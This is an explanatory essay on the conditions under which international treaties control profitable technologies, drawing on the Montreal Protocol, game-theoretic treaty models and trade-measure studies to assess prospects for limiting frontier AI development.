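# International control of a profitable technology: the conditions for regulating AI development

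## What does it take to control a technology that makes money?

In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans, and the gases were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, and the UN Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99 per cent. By contrast, annual carbon dioxide emissions from coal, oil, gas and cement rose from about 21 billion tonnes in 1987 to more than 38 billion in 2024, according to the yearly figures in Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), although governments had signed the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement in between.

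Fossil CO2 emissions will probably fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Its researchers attribute the fall to solar and wind power and to the conflict in Iran, but they do not think clean energy is growing fast enough yet for a lasting decline. Emissions have fallen before, most sharply in 2020, and risen again each time, as shown in *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

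Both industries sold useful products at a profit and did damage far from the people who profited. Anyone who wants governments to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) has to ask why a treaty nearly ended one but barely slowed the other.

### Why profit gets in the way

A rule against a profitable product imposes large losses on a few people and spreads small benefits across everyone else. The owners and workers know what they stand to lose and can pay for lobbyists, while a member of the public whose risk of skin cancer drops slightly will rarely campaign for the rule. Customers tend to side with the producers as long as there is no substitute for the product, and finance ministries often do too, because a profitable industry pays tax. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention obliges governments to protect their tobacco policy from the industry, and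 participants in *Complex Interventions for a Complex System* wanted a treaty with an equivalent article for every unhealthy commodity.

Agreements between countries face a further problem called free-riding, which means enjoying other countries' restraint without sharing its cost. Suppose ten countries all make a product that harms all ten. Giving it up costs a country $3 billion and spares each of the ten, itself included, $1 billion in damage. If all ten give it up, each is better off by $7 billion. But a country that keeps producing while the other nine stop is better off by $9 billion. If every government acts on that calculation, none of them stops and they all miss out on the $7 billion. Free-riding threatens any agreement in which a country's share of the benefit from its own restraint is smaller than what it pays.

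Leakage makes the problem worse. When a rule binds only some countries, production can move to the others, and the countries with the rule lose the industry but still suffer the harm. The Montreal negotiators anticipated this and limited CFC trade with countries outside the treaty so that factories would not relocate there, as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains.

Software can move between countries without anyone moving a factory. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, finds that the controls very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users still got it. There is also some evidence that American software firms lost market share to foreign rivals that were not bound by the controls. The deliberately weak "export-grade" versions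 left security flaws that people were still finding in 2023.

### Forms of control

Governments have several instruments, which differ in how much of the industry they leave standing.

| Form of control | What it means for producers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The activity stops altogether | Mining in Antarctica |
| Phase-out | The permitted amount falls on a timetable, usually to zero | CFCs |
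| Cap | Production may go on, up to a fixed amount | Catch quotas for whales |
| Licence | Only approved operators may work, on conditions | Nuclear power stations |
| Safety standard | Anyone may sell a product that meets a technical requirement | Double hulls on oil tankers |
| Export restriction | Firms may sell at home but not to certain buyers abroad | US controls on advanced AI chips |

Bans, phase-outs and caps restrict an industry by reducing its output. A safety standard steers an industry toward safer production without reducing output. For example, oil tankers built stronger to meet a standard still carry as much oil as before. Licences and export restrictions can do either, depending on how freely officials grant permission. Steering costs producers much less, so they resist it less, but it only helps where a safe version of the product exists.

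Restrictions can also be temporary, giving way to steering within a few years. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms, and many of them voluntarily stopped the experiments because they worried that modified microbes might cause cancer. In 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work should resume under specific safety rules.

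Similarly, some proposals for AI would "pace" its advance, meaning slow it without permanently banning it. Such a pause needs a rule for when it ends, and older treaties offer little to copy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed arms and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mostly set out how a single state may leave.

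### What counts as success

For an agreement to work, governments have to adopt the rule, producers and users have to change what they do, and the harm has to shrink. Each step can succeed without the next. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* points out that some states ratify human-rights treaties without intending to keep them, because ratification gets them into an international organisation or reduces criticism. Behaviour can also change too little to reduce the harm. According to Our World in Data's *Ozone Layer*, the cuts that governments first agreed in Montreal would have slowed the growth of ozone-depleting emissions without reversing it. Stricter amendments brought emissions down, but the hole over Antarctica kept growing until around 2000. UNEP expects the ozone there to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

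Even when the harm shrinks, the treaty may not be the reason, so researchers estimate what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). The study of the children's-rights convention used the synthetic control method, which compares a ratifying country with a weighted mix of other countries whose records matched its own before ratification, then checks whether the two diverge afterward. An earlier analysis by Simmons, which the study cites, used a different method and found a weak benefit for measles vaccination and no significant benefit for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Comparisons between countries are seldom possible for technology treaties, since a ban that covers the whole world leaves no other countries to compare.

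A technology may also have stalled because it was unprofitable. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected cases of technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the law forum Verfassungsblog. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The essay also lists nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons, the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because history books give far less attention to weapons that nobody built, and because observers tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked.

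The same sort of list can also mislead in the opposite direction, because selection bias can make treaties look more effective than they are. Governments abandoned the nuclear aircraft partly because of its cost, not because of a treaty. Treaties do forbid nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the moon, but submarines already carry nuclear missiles close to their targets and hide far better than satellites can, and nobody has yet had a good reason to pay for a moon base. A list of forbidden things that nobody did will therefore include many bans that required the parties to give up almost nothing. Blinding laser weapons are a better test, because manufacturers were already offering them for sale when governments prohibited them in 1995, although armies had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier.

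Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to separate, and does not expect restraint to come easily for AI. Past projects were easier to drop when a working product was distant and uncertain and there was nothing to sell in the meantime, when a single institution was in charge, or when the public disliked the idea. AI has these features weakly or not at all. The first matters most here, because AI developers sell each model while developing the next.

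### Five conditions

The general record of treaties is poor. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues which found that treaties have often missed their aims, except in trade and finance. Those are fields in which a member usually has something to gain directly from membership. Studies of treaties and of technology control, taken together, point to five conditions that favour success:

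1. Gain from joining: the governments that matter do better inside the agreement than outside it.
2. A substitute: another product or method gives users most of what the restricted one gave them.
3. Verification: the parties can check that the others are keeping the agreement.
4. Company support: firms in the industry help with the rule, or at least do not fight it.
5. Agreement about the harm: governments and experts broadly accept that the product does serious damage.

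The list merges several shorter ones. Hoffman and Røttingen, as summarised in *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, studied health treaties and identified incentives that match the parties' interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise breaches, and strong coalitions of supporters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol to scientific consensus, alternative technologies and payments that made cooperation attractive to poorer countries. Vermeer, who compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, stresses shared norms, physical objects that inspectors can control, and cooperation between governments and firms. Greenspon (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, adds barriers to entry, national security and the "outside options" that let a firm escape a rule. These fit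 under the five conditions because a few large producers are easier to watch than many small ones, and a government that fears for its security sees less gain in joining.

How necessary each condition is remains open to dispute. The boldest claim concerns substitutes. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, know of no clear case in which the great powers held back a potent military technology without having a substitute. Maas's collection contains a possible exception, the radiological "death dust" weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up even though an attempted treaty ban had failed. But all three countries built nuclear bombs, which looks a lot like having a substitute, so the claim survives. It covers military technology, however, and doesn't directly apply to refrigerants or petrol.

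Asilomar counts against the idea that control must begin with agreement about the harm. Laboratories everywhere observed the moratorium while the hazards were still guesswork, so shared worry was enough. But hardly anyone was selling products made with spliced DNA yet, and a pause of a year or so did very little harm to careers. The evidence on whether control needs checking and punishment is also mixed. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that treaties with an impact work more by changing norms than through long-term legal processes, but the only design feature they identify as likely to make treaties more effective is an enforcement mechanism.

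Company support may be as much a result as a cause, since a firm with a substitute to sell has good reason to welcome a ban on the old product. More generally, the conditions tend to occur together, and there are perhaps a dozen well-documented cases, so researchers cannot say precisely what happens when four are present and the fifth is missing.

### What AI adds

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Running the model means giving it a question or a task and computing the response. Training is expensive, and the developer pays for it before the model earns anything. The developer can then run the trained model for millions of paying users. Anyone else who has the parameters and enough hardware can also run it, and developers of open-weight models publish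 the parameters for anyone to copy.

Training and running AI models both take compute, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training one of the most capable models takes well over 10^25 FLOP. Developers do this work on AI chips, specialised processors that they install in data centres by the tens of thousands. Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the inputs of AI into algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, share or steal, but compute depends on chips, which are physical objects from a supply chain with several chokepoints. Many proposals for controlling AI therefore begin with chips.

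Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. Few companies do that work. The leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, followed by Chinese developers, many of which publish open-weight models.

Some people want limits on AI because they fear misuse. When researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules, it produced 40,000 candidates within hours, including the nerve agent VX. Others fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks and that people might be unable to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides draft treaty language for governments that want to stop anyone from building it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports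 a more modest complaint, that advanced AI faces less oversight than other high-risk sectors even though many people regard it as high-risk.

Opponents of limits argue that the world would forgo medicines, discoveries and growth, or that a rival country would take the lead. A joint statement that Mozilla published in 2023 argued that openness and broad access are the way to make AI safe. Many also doubt the danger. Vermeer judged in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of nuclear ones, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records the objection that nothing has united governments over AI the way the bombing of Hiroshima united them over nuclear technology.

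*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares AI's risk of human extinction to that of nuclear and biological weapons, and the economic sacrifice of limiting AI to that of environmental treaties. A government that accepts a limit on frontier AI may be giving up both income and military advantage, which few earlier agreements required.

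## When does it pay a country to join a treaty and keep to it?

No court can seize a government's assets for breaking a treaty, as it can a company's for breaking a contract. Governments join treaties only if they choose to, and when one of them breaks a treaty, the others can complain, retaliate or do nothing. The economist Scott Barrett therefore argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member gains more by keeping it than by leaving or cheating. His book *Environment and Statecraft* argues that states usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to change their incentives so that cooperating serves those interests. A few treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, do this, but Barrett thinks most do not change behaviour much.

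Governments can occasionally avoid the problem by changing who owns the resource. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) gives the example of Iceland, which extended its fishing limits in steps from three miles to 200 between 1930 and 1975. Once other countries accepted the claim, Iceland could keep foreign boats out and manage the fish better. No country can close off its air in the same way, so controlling air pollution requires a treaty.

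### Ten countries and no penalty

Suppose again that ten countries make a product that harms all ten, but that each now loses slightly more by giving it up. A country that gives up the product loses 4 and brings each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. If it stops alone, it ends up at −3. If all ten stop, each gains 10 and loses 4, for a net gain of 6. If nine stop, the tenth gains 9 without giving anything up.

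More generally, when k other countries have stopped, a country that joins them gets k + 1 − 4, which is k − 3. A country that stays out gets k. Staying out is better by 3 whatever the others do, although every country would prefer that all of them stop than that none do. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

A small group may still hold together, because if one member leaves, the rest may give up. Say five countries restrain themselves, and each gains 5 and loses 4. If one leaves, the other four gain 4 and lose 4, so they have no reason to continue. Once they stop, the country that left no longer has its net gain of 1. A group of six would not last. Each member has a net gain of 2, but if one leaves, the other five still find restraint worthwhile, and the country that left gains 5 and loses nothing. The group therefore settles at five, even if a hundred countries share the harm.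 Five members achieve half of the possible gain if there are ten countries, but only 5 per cent if there are a hundred.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to study when countries join a treaty and keep to it. The first solves for the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the reactions of outsiders together. In the second, countries interact repeatedly and can use only punishments that the members would not want to renegotiate when the time came to carry them out. In both models, when many countries share the resource, an agreement can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

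The result also holds when countries can choose how much to restrain themselves. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) let each country choose its own tax on carbon emissions. A government acting alone sets the tax equal to the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does at home. A country with a tenth of the world economy suffers about a tenth of the damage, so its tax is a tenth of what would be best for the world. If countries differ in size, the average tax as a fraction of the best one equals the sum of the squares of their shares of the world economy, which is about 12 per cent for the real world. When Nordhaus let ten equal countries form groups, they settled into five pairs, which doubled the average tax, but only to a fifth of the best level.

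A treaty can also keep its members by requiring very little of them. The first steps of restraint often cost little. Suppose a tenth of the full cut costs a country 0.15 and brings every country, including itself, 0.1. A member that quits then saves only 0.05, and a government might give that up to protect its reputation as a treaty partner. All ten countries might well stay in, but each would gain only 0.85, compared with 6 if all of them made the full cut.

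VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* sums up Barrett's prediction as "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow", meaning that either many countries promise little or a few promise a lot. Governments nearly always comply with their treaties, a record Barrett calls exemplary, but that record is less impressive if the treaties require little, because governments can easily keep a promise to do what they were going to do anyway.

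### Adding a trade measure

Members can change this calculation by restricting trade with countries that stay out, as the members of the ozone treaty did. Suppose an outsider loses 0.5 in trade for every member. If k other countries are members, staying out yields k − 0.5k, or 0.5k, while joining still yields k − 3. Joining is therefore better when k − 3 is greater than 0.5k, which happens when more than six other countries are members.

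| Other countries inside | Joining yields | Staying out yields, no trade measure | Staying out yields, with trade measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 4.5 |

Two outcomes are stable. If nobody has joined, the first country to join would drop from 0 to −3, and if everybody has joined, a country that left would drop from 6 to 4.5. The trade measure has turned joining into what Barrett calls a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most of the others are doing. All ten are better off if they all join, but they may never start, because no country gains by joining first. A government that is unsure of the others should join only if it thinks each of them is more than two-thirds likely to join, since only then can it expect more than six of the other nine to do so.

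A minimum-participation clause addresses the fear of going first, because the treaty binds nobody until a set number of countries have ratified it. If that number is eight, a government that ratifies early gives up nothing while it waits, and loses nothing if the eighth ratification never comes. Once the treaty takes effect, each of the eight has seven fellow members and gets 4, compared with 3.5 if it left. The remaining two countries then do better by joining as well.

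The number of countries required for the treaty to take effect matters a good deal. If it took effect with only four members, each would get 0 by staying and 1.5 by leaving, so the treaty would collapse. If all ten had to join, a single government could block it or demand large concessions in return for signing.

The example flatters trade measures in several ways. It assumes that members lose nothing when they cut their trade with outsiders. If each member also lost 0.5 for every outsider, joining would pay only with at least eight others inside, not seven. It also assumes that:

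- the countries are identical, when in fact a country with a huge home market can bear exclusion much better than a small exporter;
- nobody cheats in secret;
- outsiders do not hit back with trade restrictions of their own;
- production does not leak from members to outsiders.

The penalty for staying out also has to grow with the sacrifice that restraint requires. If each country gives up 4 units through restraint, full membership is stable only if an outsider loses more than a third of a unit for each member. If each gives up 7, the outsider has to lose more than two-thirds of a unit for each member, although countries would then gain only half as much from universal restraint.

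### Climate clubs

Nordhaus's climate club applies the same idea to the real economy. Members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions, which each can impose through a tax or a market in permits. They also put a uniform tariff, of perhaps 2 per cent, on everything they import from non-members. Most earlier proposals would have taxed imports by their carbon content, which Nordhaus rejects because much of a country's carbon is emitted in producing things it doesn't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a tariff on the carbon in its exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

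Nordhaus estimated how joining the club would affect the United States if the other rich countries were already members and the carbon price was $25 a tonne. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining rather than staying out. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining. Most of the difference is the $36.7 billion it would gain by levying the tariff on non-members, and the other $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the tariff itself. A large buyer that taxes its imports can push down the price that foreign sellers receive, so members profit from punishing non-members. This makes their threat more credible than most sanctions, which hurt the countries that impose them.

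Nordhaus then ran a model with 15 regions and 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a tonne, every region joined if the tariff was 2 per cent or more. At $50, a tariff of about 5 per cent was needed to achieve over 90 per cent of the possible gain, and at $100 some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. Cutting emissions gets steadily more expensive as the carbon price rises, while the damage done by a given tariff stays the same. Trade penalties of a few per cent therefore support moderate restraint better than drastic restraint, and a ban on a very profitable product would need far stronger penalties.

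All of this assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus would amend international trade law to forbid retaliation, which seems a lot to ask of the countries that would be penalized. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2018) allows outsiders to retaliate. Linking trade to climate then helps in fewer circumstances, and at best it produces a coordination game like the one in the table, where countries gain most if they all join but staying out is safer.

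They also had people play the game in a laboratory. Some groups never tried the link, and some that tried it failed to coordinate, which in this game means a trade war. Groups did better when trade was worth a lot compared with the climate benefit. When it was worth less, they did best under a rule much like a minimum-participation clause. The link took effect only if a majority voted for it, and everyone who had voted yes then had to contribute.

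Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries with different demand for fuel and different damage from emissions. The threat of an embargo could rescue a treaty, make no difference or backfire, depending on how much the groups differed. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, worries that trade restrictions strong enough to work may not be credible or legitimate, and recommends splitting the climate problem into smaller linked agreements. Nordhaus himself presents the club as an extended example, not a draft treaty, and warns that it could endanger an open trading system that took decades to negotiate.

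### Paying countries to join

Members can also make side payments to countries that would otherwise lose by joining. Suppose one of the ten countries is poor and would gain nothing from any country's restraint, including its own. Stopping would cost it 4 and bring the other nine a total of 9. If the nine pay it a total of 5, or about 0.56 each, all ten are better off.

But each of the nine would rather let the other eight pay. The free-riding problem is now about who funds the payment instead of who shows restraint. Barrett sees the same shift in the payments under the Montreal Protocol, where the hard part became getting rich countries to pay poor countries to cut emissions, rather than getting rich countries to cut their own. Payments make a treaty acceptable to countries with different costs, but Barrett argues that on their own they do almost nothing to enforce it.

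Nordhaus's proposed climate club leaves out payments between members, though it exempts the poorest countries from its obligations. Bargaining over such payments can go on without end. Suppose three countries agree to split a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can then propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third, and they win if a majority decides. The third can respond by offering one of them a still better deal, and so on. A single carbon price gives governments less to bargain over, but it doesn't compensate countries with high costs, so they have more reason to stay out.

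### When a country would harm itself

In every case so far, a country gains by carrying on alone. But some technologies might harm a country that develops them alone. Suppose a project would earn a country 4 but might cause an accident in which every country, including the developer, would lose 20. If the others are holding back, a government that puts the chance of an accident above one in five will hold back too, without the threat of a penalty, because its expected loss is more than 4. At one in two, for example, it expects to lose 10. A government that puts the chance at one in ten expects to lose only 2, so it goes ahead.

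These two governments may want the same things and disagree only about how likely the accident is. Evidence could settle that disagreement, whereas a tariff would leave it unresolved. Free-riding is mostly not a problem here, because a country that runs the project exposes itself to the accident too. Nordhaus remarks that governments negotiate on their own estimates of their interests, whether those are right or wrong. Better estimates change little for carbon, because each country suffers only a small share of the damage it causes, but in this case they can decide whether a country joins and complies. People who fear that nobody could control a superintelligence see building one as this kind of problem.

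Governments that believe in the danger still need a treaty, because one sceptical government can expose everyone to the accident. Once the sceptic starts a project, the other nine would have no reason to forgo their own gains of 4 if a second project added nothing to the danger, and restraint could collapse even among frightened governments. But the sceptic expects a net gain of only 2, and nine countries that could each withhold 0.5 in trade would cost it 4.5, which more than cancels that gain. The less a government doubts the danger, the smaller the penalty or payment needed to bring it into the treaty.

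### What studies of real treaties have found

The finding that treaties have mostly failed outside trade and finance comes from a synthesis that Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of those reported their results in enough detail to combine, co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

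In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. By contrast, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with two of the largest benefits even on social outcomes: less child labour and easier migration to new member countries.

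Barrett's theory offers an explanation for the difference. A trade treaty's main benefit is access to other members' markets, which members can withhold from any country that stays out or cheats, whereas clean air reaches those countries too. Consistent with this, Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had a formal enforcement mechanism.

Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help the other treaties. It meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The researchers planned this comparison before seeing the data and listed it in the review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

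The finding fits the theory, but it is based on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental ones and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the evidence for enforcement therefore seems to come from only two treaties, both environmental. Governments may also have accepted penalties in those two because they already meant to comply.

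Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better, and suggest that large conferences weaken their texts until everyone can agree. This is close to Barrett's choice between broad and deep treaties. Poirier and Hoffman's results on timing fit the theory less well. Studies found the largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller ones at ratification, and none when the treaty came into force. The researchers take this pattern as evidence that treaties work mainly by changing norms, but it could equally arise because governments sign once they have already decided to change.

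That last possibility affects nearly all such research, because governments choose which treaties to join. A useless treaty looks effective if the governments that sign it would have behaved well anyway. Repressive governments may also sign for the diplomatic credit, which can make a useful treaty look harmful. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) responds to von Stein's criticism that treaties mainly screen governments and do not constrain them. It accepts that the bias is a serious problem but argues that a treaty can do both. One study of the UN Convention Against Torture found that countries were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that the treaty made torture more likely. A treaty may also appear to have no effect just because nobody has studied it well enough to find one, and 53 treaties are a tiny sample of the more than 250,000 that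 exist.

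## Why did the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals work?

The Montreal Protocol met all five conditions for success by the mid-1990s, but it would have met hardly any of them a decade earlier. At that time, European governments opposed binding cuts, chemical companies said they had no workable replacement for most uses of CFCs, and nobody had measured a loss of ozone over the places where most people live.

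### From a hypothesis to a treaty

General Motors developed CFCs in the 1920s as a refrigerant that, unlike earlier ones, was neither flammable nor toxic. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean circuit boards. The chemicals are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that radiation breaks them down there and releases chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is a catalyst and is not used up in the reaction, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

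American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before their government acted, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007). In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from all but essential aerosols. The ban cost little because other propellants were available.

CFC producers resisted wider controls. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", and a company spokesman estimated that industries relying on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people. European governments mostly sided with their own producers. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick (2005), recalled that his team once came across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead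 of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Developing countries had other concerns. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

For a while the scientific case grew weaker. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent. No model had predicted this, and nobody could yet show that CFCs were responsible, but the ozone hole alarmed people much more than a gradual decline had.

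In the negotiations that followed, the United States proposed a cut of 95 per cent and the European Community a freeze. They settled in September 1987 on a 50 per cent cut by 1998, and on a freeze from 1992 for halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Firm evidence came in March 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel, set up by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent and blamed CFCs. Governments had agreed to halve production on the strength of a disputed theory and an unexplained hole, but they agreed to end it only after this evidence arrived.

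### From half to nothing

The negotiators had expected to revise the treaty. Article 6, as UNEP quotes it, requires members to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990, using reports from panels of scientific, technical and economic experts. The first reports arrived in 1989. According to UNEP's *Final Report* of a meeting that year, its director, Mostafa Tolba, told delegates that the reports' most important conclusion was that the Protocol must be strengthened. The technical panel thought members could cut the five controlled CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000.

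In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000. In Copenhagen two years later, they moved the date up to 1996. The treaty made such changes fairly easy. Members can vote to tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list, and the new timetable binds all of them without further ratification. Adding a chemical takes a formal amendment, which each country has to ratify. The list has grown from eight chemicals to more than 90.

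Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that company decisions drove these revisions more than science or diplomacy did. DuPont publicly backed a complete phase-out in March 1988. In April 1989 the German producer Hoechst promised to stop by 1995, and Germany then pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster. The expert panels included people from industry, so governments had a good idea of what was feasible before they voted. But the companies were also responding to governments. Hoechst acted after a German parliamentary commission had called for a 95 per cent cut, and DuPont knew that the rules were about to get stricter.

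### The rules and the money

The treaty limits both production and consumption, because a country limited only in production could have imported all it wanted, and one limited only in consumption could have kept producing for export. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, so officials could collect these figures from factories and customs posts without inspecting the products that contained CFCs.

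The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and they had done so by January 1989. Members then stopped buying CFCs from non-members, later stopped selling to them, and restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but decided in 1993 that this was impractical. Such measures hurt outsiders more as membership grows. The effect was especially strong for CFCs, Florian Jehn points out in a 2026 overview, because once the main producing countries had joined, a non-member could hardly buy the chemicals anywhere.

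Developing countries had a different complaint. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90 per cent of CFCs. The 1987 text gave developing countries a grace period: they could increase their use up to a fixed level for ten years, and then had another ten to halve it. India and China still stayed out. In 1990 the members added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching, such as replacing equipment in a refrigerator factory. They set aside $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million for when China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

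Members have since enlarged the Fund to $440 million for 2000–2002 and $965 million for 2024–2026. Some of the money has paid producers directly to stop production. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories in stages.

Accounts differ on which of these provisions mattered most. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits credible sanctions and enforcement, whereas *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) gives the Fund the most credit. The timing suggests the Fund mattered more for China and India, since the trade measures had been in the text since 1987 without bringing either country in. But those measures were only starting to take effect in 1990, so both countries could also see that staying out would soon become expensive. Because every country eventually joined, nobody can compare members with countries that never did.

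The treaty also allows exemptions for essential uses that matter for health, safety or the functioning of society and have no acceptable alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main example. The exemptions removed the most emotive argument against a ban and did little harm to the ozone layer, but they also gave industry something to lobby for. In 1993 American car makers pointed out that 140 million cars had air conditioning that ran on CFCs, while DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994. The US government, which had been pressing for a faster phase-out, had to ask DuPont to continue production for another year.

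Farmers who used methyl bromide, a poisonous gas for sterilising soil, did even better. According to Jehn, lobbyists got the grounds for an exemption widened to include "significant market disruption". That delayed the phase-out by several years, although methyl bromide turned out to be fairly easy to replace.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of America's CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. But CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987, Falkner reports, and their profit margins were below average. The aerosol ban had left American factories with spare capacity. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) found in *There's Money in the Air* that CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, had stayed flat for more than a decade.

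DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its rules beyond aerosols, but the threat of regulation soon faded, and DuPont and its competitors dropped the research. The research resumed in 1986, when regulation was again likely. DuPont spent more than $30 million on it in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

DuPont changed its public position in two steps. In September 1986 it announced support for a treaty to limit worldwide emissions, while insisting that current levels posed no immediate danger. It resisted deep cuts throughout the negotiations and for some months afterwards. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not call for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", in a letter quoted in the campaign paper *Du Pont*. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March. On 24 March DuPont called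 for a total phase-out and told the EPA and Congress that a 50 per cent cut was too weak, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

Maxwell and Briscoe, who drew on accounts from DuPont officials, think the prospect of profit was the main reason. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But no customer would pay that much while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. On this view, the company had effectively made its decision in 1986, and the 1988 announcement only sped it up.

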